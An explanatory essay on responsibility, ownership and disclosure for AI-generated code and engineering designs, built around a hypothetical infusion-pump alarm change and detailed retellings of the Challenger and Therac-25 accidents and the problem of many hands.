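# Responsibility for AI-generated code and engineering design: what engineering accidents teach about ownership and disclosure

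## The questions that AI-generated code and design raise

When an AI system helps write a program or an engineering design, it is often unclear who must answer for the result, who owns it, and whom its makers must tell about the AI. These questions arise for any artefact, which here means code, a drawing, a specification or another design document that others will rely on. Firms faced the same difficulty before AI when they worked together on bridges, aircraft and medical machines. Engineers, courts and regulators developed seals, liability rules, safety standards and reporting duties to deal with failures in that shared work. AI systems now do part of the work, but they hold no licence and pay no damages.

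An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. If the tube kinks, the pressure rises and an alarm sounds. Suppose that hospitals complain of false alarms, and an engineer at the manufacturer tells a coding agent to make the alarm ignore brief jumps in pressure. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits files, runs tests and submits changes with little human input. The agent rewrites the routine that smooths the sensor readings, every test passes, another engineer approves the change, and hospitals install the new version. False alarms drop, but at very low flow rates, which nobody tested, the alarm for a real blockage now sounds several minutes late, and one patient goes without a drug that was maintaining their blood pressure.

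At least seven parties were involved in that change. The model developer trained the language model that produced the code. The tool vendor built the agent around the model and chose its default settings (sometimes one company does both). The engineer wrote the instruction and left out the low flow rates. The reviewer read the change and approved it. Their employer, the manufacturer, decided how much time reviews get and which tests a release must pass. A certifier, which may be a regulator or a private testing body, examined the evidence that the pump is safe. The hospital bought the pump, installed the update and trained the nurses. Each could have done something differently, and each can blame the other six, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of many hands.

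### How the work gets made

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to reach a given goal. A program called the harness sends the model the task description and a list of tools, such as a file search, an editor or a command line. The model replies with text that may include a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool, first asking the user for permission if the settings require it, then adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model's reply marks the task as finished.

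For the pump, the agent might search for the alarm routine, edit it, try to compile the program, read the compiler's error message, edit again, and run the tests until they pass. If the project has no suitable tests, the user can tell the agent to write them, so the same system produces both the work and the check on it. Some developers approve every action, while others let the harness accept whatever the model requests and look only at the finished change, as Robbes and colleagues describe. Many projects also keep guidance files, which are plain-text instructions on conventions and commands. The harness gives these to the model automatically, so a colleague who wrote such a file months ago may have influenced the alarm change without knowing about it.

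The finished change then goes through the usual software workflow. A project keeps its files and their history in a repository, often on GitHub, the largest website for hosting code. A commit is a recorded set of changes with an author, a date and a short message. The message may end in a commit trailer, a standard line such as "Co-authored-by" followed by a name. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the project's main version. In code review, another person reads the proposal, asks for corrections, and approves or rejects it. Many agents list themselves as co-author of a commit, and some open pull requests from their own accounts, but users can turn these marks off.

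In one kind of AI-assisted physical design, which vendors call generative design, an engineer enters the loads, fixed points, material and manufacturing method. The program generates many candidate shapes, simulates how each would perform, varies the better ones and presents a selection for the engineer to choose from. Other tools, based on language models, draft calculations, specifications and reports from a written request. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) includes developing designs, analysing alternatives and preparing documentation among the uses of AI. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 21 leaders from engineering firms, clients, insurers, licensing bodies and other groups.

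Before a contractor builds from a design, colleagues check it, and for much work that affects public safety, a licensed engineer then seals it. The seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number, usually accompanied by a signature and date. By sealing a drawing, the engineer formally takes professional responsibility for it, and building officials and contractors rely on the seal. Most software has no equivalent. An approval in code review shows that a colleague accepted the change, and any further commitment by that colleague depends on the project or employer.

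### Five questions that get confused

People who ask who is "responsible" for the late alarm may mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists causality, blameworthiness, accountability, liability and the duties of a role among the notions that overlap with moral responsibility. For code and design, it helps to ask separately who caused the fault, who is to blame, who must answer for the work, who pays, and who holds the property rights.

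What caused a failure is a question of fact, and it usually has several correct answers. The new smoothing routine delayed the alarm. The vague instruction, the missing test and the approval were also causes in a sense, because without any one of them the fault might never have reached a patient.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known that harm might follow, and was free to act otherwise. An engineer who approved AI-generated code unread to save an hour may meet all three conditions for blame, but one who read it closely and missed an interaction that few specialists would have spotted may not meet the second. That condition is harder to judge when a technology is new. The encyclopedia retells a case that Batya Friedman discussed in 1990, in which a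 programmer released a worm, a self-copying program, that spread over the internet far faster than he had expected. Friedman asked whether this was negligence at a time when the whole profession had little experience of worms. That excuse would be unconvincing today, and what counts as careless use of a coding agent may change in the same way as engineers learn how agents fail.

Answerability is the duty to explain an artefact, correct it and take the consequences if it fails. A person can be answerable without being to blame, and an organisation can assign answerability before anything goes wrong. If the manufacturer names one engineer as answerable for the alarm software, that engineer must be able to explain why the smoothing routine works as it does and must make sure any fault is repaired, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The consequences might be professional discipline, the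 loss of a job or just the work of putting things right.

Who pays is also a separate question. The manufacturer may owe the patient compensation, its insurer may supply the money, and a contract with the tool vendor may or may not let the manufacturer recover some of it. Making any of these payments does not establish whether any individual behaved badly.

The last question, about property, causes trouble mainly because "own" has two meanings. A manager who tells an engineer to "own" the alarm software means that the engineer must answer for it. Owning something as property means holding legal title to it through copyright, patent or contract, which determines who may copy, sell or license it. Often one person answers for the work and another holds the title. An employed programmer commonly has to answer to colleagues for code whose copyright belongs to the employer, and a consulting engineer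 may seal drawings after signing the rights in them over to a client. GitHub uses the word in the manager's sense. A project can keep a file named CODEOWNERS, which lists the people GitHub requests reviews from when each part of the code changes, but being listed gives them no legal claim to the code.

### Three kinds of disclosure

"Disclosure" is just as ambiguous. In one sense, origin disclosure, it means telling others that AI was used to make an artefact, and how. For the pump, the engineer might name the agent in a commit trailer or describe its part in the pull request. The reviewer would be the first to learn this, and may read the change differently as a result. The employer, the certifier and the hospital may want the same information later, for instance to decide how much more testing to require.

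Hazard disclosure means telling others about a known defect, a warning sign or an accident, regardless of who or what made the artefact. Once a nurse or a test engineer notices the late alarm, the manufacturer, the regulator and every other hospital that runs the same version need to know. A clear warning about low flow rates would protect patients even if it never mentioned AI, because it would give hospitals information about the hazard that an "AI-assisted" label lacks.

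Disclosure of evidence happens in litigation. If the patient sues, court rules can require the manufacturer to give relevant documents to the opposing party and its lawyers, a process that American lawyers call discovery. The court sees whatever they submit to it. The documents could include the engineer's instruction, the agent's session log, the review comments and any earlier complaints about the alarm. This kind of disclosure comes after the harm and depends on someone having kept the records.

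### How common AI-made work has become

Hardly anyone can count AI-written code directly, so researchers count the traces that coding agents leave. Two widely circulated figures appear in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), a study of the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. It puts the adoption of coding agents in early 2026 at close to 30% of GitHub projects overall and 76% of new ones. Both figures come from a team that includes all three researchers, and both are at the upper end of a range.

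Robbes and colleagues estimated overall adoption of coding agents by searching 128,018 projects for agents' configuration files, co-author lines and pull requests. In February 2026 they estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% of the projects had adopted an agent; a rerun in April gave 26.5% to 32.9%. Adoption had grown quickly since mid-October 2025, for which the team's earlier *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives an estimate of 15% to 19%.

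The figure for new projects comes from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). The team examined 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025 and found traces of coding agents in 9,190 of them, or 71.8%. The 76% figure adds an estimate of hidden use. Of the projects with agent files, 73.2% also had visible agent commits, so the team assumed the same share for agent-using projects without such files. They found 1,510 projects with visible agent commits but no agent files. Dividing 1,510 by 0.732 gives about 2,062 projects that likely used agents, which raises the total to 9,742, or 76.2%.

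Both percentages are shares of projects, not of code, and one trace of an agent is enough to count a project as an adopter. But agent use was also heavier in the newer projects, where the median share of commits with an agent's mark was close to 30%, against about 10% in the older ones. The sample leaves out small and obscure projects, since each needed at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 "stars", which GitHub users give to bookmark projects that interest them. It also contains a great many tools for AI agents, and the developers of such tools are unusually likely to use agents themselves.

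Counts of pull requests come closer to measuring actual work. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub's annual survey of activity on its site, *Octoverse* (2026), reported that the share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to above 40% in September, when there were 110 million of them. Outsiders who rely on visible marks get lower numbers. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a public tracker, found agents' marks on 21% of the public pull requests it had sampled up to the end of October. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers about a million repositories of critical open-source software, where the share with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The counts differ in date and in the projects they cover, and GitHub's activity totals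 generally include private repositories, which outsiders cannot see. Switched-off marks probably also account for some of the gap, though nobody can tell how much.

The evidence for engineering firms is thinner and consists of surveys. *5 Numbers That Define Engineering’s Business Outlook in 2026* (Jain, 2026) reports on a January poll of 628 leaders of American engineering firms. It found that 47% of firms had a formal AI strategy, 18 percentage points more than a year earlier. The share was 82% among firms with at least 500 staff, but only 11% among those with 25 or fewer. A firm can have a strategy without using AI. In December 2025, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported on a worldwide survey of 1,000 building-industry professionals by the software company Bluebeam. Only 27% used AI in their operations, and 43% still relied on physical signatures and approvals.

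The 2026 figure closest to design work concerns contractors. Deloitte's *Engineering and Construction Industry Outlook* cites a survey by the software firm Sage and the Associated General Contractors of America in which 61% of firms either used AI or planned to invest more in it. Administration was the most common area, at 45%, while design and preconstruction stood at 20%. None of these surveys counted drawings, so sealed engineering work has no equivalent of GitHub's 40%.

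### Why old accidents serve as precedents

Three accidents from the 1980s recur in discussions of engineering responsibility. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in 1986. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981, after a change to their supports had passed between a steel fabricator and the design engineers. These accidents are precedents only in the sense that new cases can be compared with them, and they don't bind courts that hear claims about AI.

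The comparison rests on how people divided the work. In each accident, several organisations contributed, and people approved or relied on work that others had done. Investigators later reconstructed much of who knew what, and when, in more detail than companies usually publish voluntarily. Enough time has also passed to see which rules and habits changed afterwards. An important difference is that people designed the shuttle, the radiation machine and the walkways, and investigators could ask many of them for their reasons. For the pump, an investigator would have the engineer's instruction, the reviewer's comments and the log of the agent's session, if anyone had kept it.

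## How responsibility was spread in the Challenger and Therac-25 accidents

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching, but the officials who gave final approval never heard about their objections. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, questioned the main participants and collected years of their memos. Its report shows how far information about a known hazard travelled up through the shuttle programme's management and where it stopped.

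### The joint and its O-rings

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster from stacked steel cases. Where two cases met, a tongue on the rim of one fitted into a U-shaped slot on the rim of the other. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter inch thick, ran around this "field joint" to keep the burning gas in, and putty shielded them from the heat. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring, called the primary, into the gap and seal it. If the primary failed, the secondary ring behind it was meant to seal the gap instead.

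In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water under pressure, and the joint's tongue and slot bent apart, widening the gap just when the rings needed to be squeezed tightly. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract, considered the design unacceptable unless it was changed. He drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed. The Rogers Commission found no reply to them, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

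In December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had rotated. They reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning it had no dependable backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983 and flights continued. Some tracking documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint under its old classification long afterwards, and several managers kept treating the secondary ring as a backup in all but the worst cases.

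Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it began to burn them, NASA and Thiokol worked out how much damage a ring could take. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and a ring with 95 thousandths missing had sealed in the laboratory. Flights went ahead on that margin of about 5%. One safety check probably made matters worse. Technicians blew air into the joint before launch to make sure that the rings sealed. When they raised the test pressure, the air made more holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. Only one of the first nine missions had damage or leakage at a field joint, but more than half of the missions after the change did.

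Cold added to the danger. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far, and inspectors found grease blackened by soot behind the primary rings of two field joints. Thiokol then tested how well O-ring material stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real joint, the secondary ring had less than a fifth of a second before its chances of sealing began to fall.

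### The launch constraint and its waivers

In June 1985, Thiokol's staff took apart a nozzle joint from the rear of a booster that had flown in April. The primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had apparently never sealed. Gas had also eroded the secondary O-ring. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, and the centre's problem assessment committee responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, this blocked further launches until engineers had solved the problem or could give sufficient reasons why it would not occur on the next flight.

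Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He testified that it required him to show, before each flight, that any new damage was within the range covered by tests. The constraint was recorded against the nozzle joint. Marshall's problem report on the field joints, one of which failed on Challenger, had no similar entry. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he trusted the erosion analysis for the field joints after it had failed for the nozzle. He answered that Marshall blamed the nozzle problem on a leak test done at too low a pressure, and that the field joints were already tested at a higher pressure.

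Before each flight, readiness reviews went up through four levels. Contractors, at Level IV, certified their parts in writing to project managers such as Mulloy at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, at NASA headquarters, was at Level I. NASA's rules required project managers to report launch constraints to Level II, but according to the Rogers Commission, neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice-president, signed the certificate for Challenger's boosters on 9 January 1986. It did not mention the O-ring problem, and the Commission found no mention of it in the several inches of paper from the later reviews either.

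A mistaken entry in the tracking system helped keep the O-ring constraint from coming up as an open item in the final review. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, listed 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although he belonged to a task force that was still looking for a fix. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had refused the request, but the staff who ran the system marked the problem closed on 23 January, five days before the launch.

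In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters officials on all the seal damage up to then. They called for faster work on a fix but advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission concluded that this history was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Moore and Aldrich can claim they didn't know about the constraint or the engineers' worry about cold, but headquarters had enough information to ask questions.

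### The teleconference of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site could fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They raised their concern with Marshall in a first call at 5.45 pm, Florida time. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood that they wanted a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into, and decided not to involve Level II.

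A second call began at 8.45 pm between Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the launch site in Florida. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist, argued that a cold ring would be too stiff to seal in time, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. When others asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, still recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F, and Kilminster supported him.

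George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to confer, but the break lasted about half an hour.

By Boisjoly's account, Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in Utah, opened this private discussion by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, and gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers (Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins) made the final decision. They reasoned that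 the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far and that the secondary would seal if it didn't, although NASA had officially stopped counting on that backup in 1982.

At about 11 pm, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. At Hardy's request, Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it. Shortly afterwards, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said the O-rings were a Level III issue that they had resolved. Marshall's director, William Lucas, who was outside the formal launch chain, heard of Thiokol's original objection the next morning. He did not pass it on because he had seen the signed fax and considered the matter settled.

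Lund told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove that a booster was ready to fly. That evening its engineers had tried to prove that the booster would fail, and they could not. They might have made a better case with data that NASA and Thiokol already had, but neither organisation had compared damage and temperature across all the flights before the launch. The participants compared only flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found three cases of damage in 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, but damage on all four flights at 63°F or colder. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

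### Two views of individual fault

The Rogers Commission found that the decision process was seriously flawed and that no system forced all levels of management to consider launch constraints and waivers. It also criticised people's conduct, saying that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves and that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". On this account, certain people knew of a danger and chose not to report it. Reinartz confirmed in his testimony that he had decided not to raise the matter with Level II.

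Boisjoly blames Thiokol's managers more directly. In *Ethical Decisions*, he calls the private discussion an "unethical decision-making forum" and says that management would let nothing interfere with making and shipping boosters. He had worked on the joints since 1981, so he is a strong witness to the technical warnings. He is less reliable on his managers' motives, since he had lost the argument that night. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his own thinking.

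The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the Commission's records and conducting her own interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers and managers repeated the same steps for years. They noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, studied it, formally accepted the risk, and launched. They then took each safe return as evidence that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that a group comes to treat as normal what its own earlier standards would have counted as a failure. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule. Thiokol's engineers also took part in the process, and in February 1985 the company described the seal damage as "not desirable but is acceptable".

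Vaughan also argued that large organisations hide information without anyone intending it, because each level shortens what it passes up. The Commission's history of the seals includes an example. After the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy presented the review at Marshall with an 18-page analysis that included a warning about low temperatures. The version that reached Level I was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

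The Commission and Vaughan largely agree on what happened but disagree about how much to blame individuals. Both describe how NASA and Thiokol kept raising the amount of damage they would accept, which Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared to Russian roulette. If the Commission is right, Mulloy and Reinartz met two of the usual conditions for blame, since they could have told Aldrich and knew why it might matter. If Vaughan is right, they sincerely believed they understood the risk, and other managers in their jobs would probably have done the same, so replacing them would have done little to prevent another accident.

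Vaughan's explanation is most convincing for the years before 1986, when dozens of people accepted the damage in small steps. It is weaker for the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers had just said that this launch would be outside all previous experience, which was the whole basis for accepting the risk. Mulloy and Reinartz could have told Aldrich this in a minute, during a call they were making anyway. It is easy to say who was answerable here, though not who was to blame. Mulloy told the Commission that he had "ultimate responsibility for the launch readiness" of the boosters.

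### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

In the Therac-25 accidents, the people closest to the danger did not know about it. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the machine to treat cancer, and eleven hospitals and clinics used one. Six patients received radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three died from the effects. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

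The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which magnets spread out to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it produced X-rays by firing an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could kill the patient.

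AECL's earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, which are physical devices that stop a machine from running in an unsafe state, whatever its software commands. The computer on those models was only a convenience, and the machines could work without it. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for many of the safety checks and left out much of the protective hardware.

The software had at least two dangerous faults. The first was a race condition, an error that occurs only when events happen in a certain order or at a certain speed. At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, saw that the prescription was for electrons and quickly changed the entry to "e". The overdose then came about as follows:

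1. When the operator reached the bottom of the screen, one part of the program treated the entry as complete. It chose the beam settings for X-rays and started to adjust a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. During those eight seconds the program should have kept checking for changes. A mistake in the code switched the check off after the first magnet.
3. The operator changed the entry to electrons. Another part of the program read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
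4. The program never compared the turntable position with the beam settings. The screen said "beam ready", and the operator started the treatment.

The patient received the strong beam without the target or filter in its path. The radiation overwhelmed the machine's detectors, so the display showed a dose far below the prescribed one. It also showed the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed, which gave the patient a second dose. The operator could neither see nor hear the patient, because the video display was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken.

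The second fault caused the last accident, at Yakima in Washington State. The program used a counter to signal that it still had to check the turntable, and it skipped the check when the counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, and the beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient. Leveson and Turner could not determine which software faults, if any, caused the other three accidents, though they thought the one at Hamilton, Ontario, probably involved software.

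AECL had carried out a safety analysis in March 1983, after the machine had gone on sale. Its engineers drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to its possible causes and gives each a probability. Software had taken over the safety checks, but the engineers assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and stated that any remaining ones were "not included in the analysis". They therefore counted only hardware faults and random disturbances as possible causes of computer failure. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion, without justification.

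### Who knew where the code came from

One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code that dated to 1972. The software had very little documentation. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for a test plan, AECL replied that no single plan existed, because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

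The same manager apparently did not know that the program also contained routines from the Therac-20. AECL found out only after Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, investigated why the fuses on his own Therac-20 blew whenever a new class of students began to use it. He found that the students, who made many typing mistakes, were triggering the same software error as in Tyler. The Therac-20 still had hardware protective circuits that shut it down before the beam could come on, so the error that killed people on the Therac-25 was only a nuisance on the older machine.

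Leveson and Turner conclude that reusing software does not guarantee safety, because safety is a property of the whole system in which the software runs. Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware* (1995), adds that AECL mistook reliability for safety. The program had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that record discouraged people from looking for rare, fatal errors.

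### What AECL told the hospitals

A typical single treatment was about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are later estimates, some from attempts to recreate the accident.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's early explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The machine could not fail in the way that the hospital suspected |
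| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty switch on the turntable |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Neither the machine nor the operator could have caused the injury |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | An overdose was impossible; perhaps an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | A software fault, once the hospital had shown how to reproduce it |
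| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | A software fault, after a week of hardware checks |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL improved the turntable switches and announced that safety had increased by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. It had not reproduced the fault, and it wrote in its own report that it could only suspect the cause. It also wrote to American users, asking them to check the turntable but not mentioning that a patient had been hurt. When the hospital in Yakima reported the third injury, AECL replied that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital staff believed the claim about improved safety and recorded the cause as unknown. One of them X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the burns.

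The first accident in Tyler happened a month after that letter. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said he asked AECL's engineers about other overdoses and they told him they knew of none. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton accident, and the patient from Marietta had sued the company four months earlier. Hager put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, after tests found nothing wrong. Four days later it gave the second Tyler patient a fatal dose. Hager and the operator then practised the sequence of keystrokes until they could type it fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them the keystrokes had to be typed quickly.

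In its next letter, AECL told hospitals to stop using the key that moved the cursor up, remove its cap and tape over the contacts. The FDA rejected this notice because it did not describe the defect or the danger, or explain why the key should be disabled. At a meeting in March 1987, users asked for the source code and for an audit trail, a printed record to help them diagnose faults. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the company would not release the code and that the computer had too little memory for an audit trail.

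In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November. AECL agreed to it only after the sixth accident. In February 1987, at the regulators' request, AECL told hospitals to stop routine treatment. The final recall plan, in July, added hardware that could shut off the beam without the software.

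Leveson and Turner consider it a serious mistake to look for a single cause. They point to poor follow-up of accident reports, overconfidence in software combined with the removal of interlocks, weak software engineering and unrealistic risk estimates. Most of these were company decisions or habits, so blaming the lone programmer would miss much of what went wrong. The FDA also played some part, because it let the Therac-25 onto the market under a procedure that required AECL to show only that the machine was as safe and effective as an existing product.

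The evidence on Therac-25 is much thinner than on Challenger. Regulators examined the defects and the repairs, but Leveson writes that the accidents were "never officially investigated", and no public body examined AECL as the Rogers Commission examined NASA. She and Turner had to infer most of their account of how AECL developed and managed the software. The parties settled the lawsuit before lawyers could question the programmer, and none of the AECL employees who testified could describe his training or experience. Many of the documents behind the account are not public, so other researchers cannot check them.

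### How far the comparison with AI goes

Both cases are well known because they ended in disaster. NASA accepted many other risks that did no harm, and the clinic in Tyler treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the machine's first accident there. The cases can show how responsibility breaks down, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, with or without AI.

Challenger is a precedent for cases in which people know about a hazard but do not pass the warning on. Aldrich and Moore did not receive the warning about cold. Everyone involved knew who had designed the joint, so more information about its origin would have made no difference. A warning could be lost in the same way with the infusion pump if a test engineer noticed the late alarm and a manager closed the report because it had been open too long.

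AI changes who is likely to notice a hazard. Boisjoly and Thompson could object because they had worked on the joint for years. If an agent writes the pump's alarm routine, the manufacturer may have nobody who knows the routine well enough to object. The agent might mention in its output that it had not tested low flow rates, but that warning would be useful only if someone read it and passed it on.

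The Therac-25 is a precedent for reusing code without its original safeguards. A model learns from programs that ran on other systems with different protections. It might write a smoothing routine that is harmless in a pump with a separate mechanical pressure limit but dangerous in one without it. Information about origin is more useful here than in the Challenger case. If AECL's quality assurance manager had known which routines came from the Therac-20 and what hardware had surrounded them, he could have asked what the older machine's circuits were protecting against. A general label such as "contains reused code" would not have given him that information.

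For AI-generated code, that history may be impossible to find. AECL's engineers could compare the Therac-25 program with its predecessors, but a model's output often has no identifiable predecessor. AECL's programmer left in 1986, presumably taking much of his knowledge of the code with him. When an agent writes the code, there may never have been a person with that knowledge. Today's engineers are better off in other ways, because a repository records every change and an agent can quickly write missing tests and documentation. AECL said in 1987 that its software documentation would take more than a year. Documentation written afterwards can describe what the code does, but the reasons for a design choice may be lost if nobody recorded them at the time.

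The Therac-25 accidents are also unusual among software accidents because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation nobody thought to include. The late alarm was a requirements mistake. The engineer never mentioned low flow rates, so an agent could have followed the instruction without any coding errors and still produced a dangerous pump.

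## Why nobody seems responsible, and the replies

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where many officials contribute to each policy. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or everyone together, and Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging each official separately, by asking whether that person helped cause the result and could have acted otherwise.

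Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) applies the usual conditions for blame to large organisations. A person is to blame only if they helped to cause the outcome and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

### How a group can meet conditions that no member meets

Suppose that a test engineer at the pump manufacturer does notice the late alarm before the release. Three employees now matter:

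| Person | Helped to cause the late alarm | Could have prevented it | Knew of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who instructed the agent | Yes | Yes | No, because she thought hospitals never ran the pump so slowly |
| Test engineer | No | No, because he could file a report but not hold a release | Yes |
| Release manager | Yes | Yes | No, because he saw the number of open reports but not their contents |
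| All three together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As a group, they caused the fault, knew about it and could have stopped it, but no row above the last has all three yeses. Challenger was similar, since the engineers who feared the cold could not stop the launch and the officials with the final say had not heard their concerns.

Thompson accepts that such cases exist but thinks people use them as an excuse too often. Ignorance does not excuse anyone if it was deliberate or negligent. A release manager who did not foresee this particular fault still has no excuse if he should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, for instance because his engineers were under pressure to finish. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the choices they had, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship.

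Another common excuse is that someone else would have approved the change anyway. In a large organisation this is often true, because one employee can replace another. But if it excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore sets aside any other act that was enough to produce the outcome, and counts an act as a cause if the outcome could not then have happened without it.

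It also helps to describe the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for all of the patient's injury, but someone decided that the release needed no test at low flow rates. But Thompson concedes that the harm can exceed the sum of the individual faults. One person made a wrong assumption and another did not open a report, and neither lapse seems bad enough to justify blaming that person for a serious injury.

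### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in 1996 that computers make it less likely that anyone will step forward to answer for a harm. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. It does not discuss coding agents, but all four barriers apply to AI-generated code.

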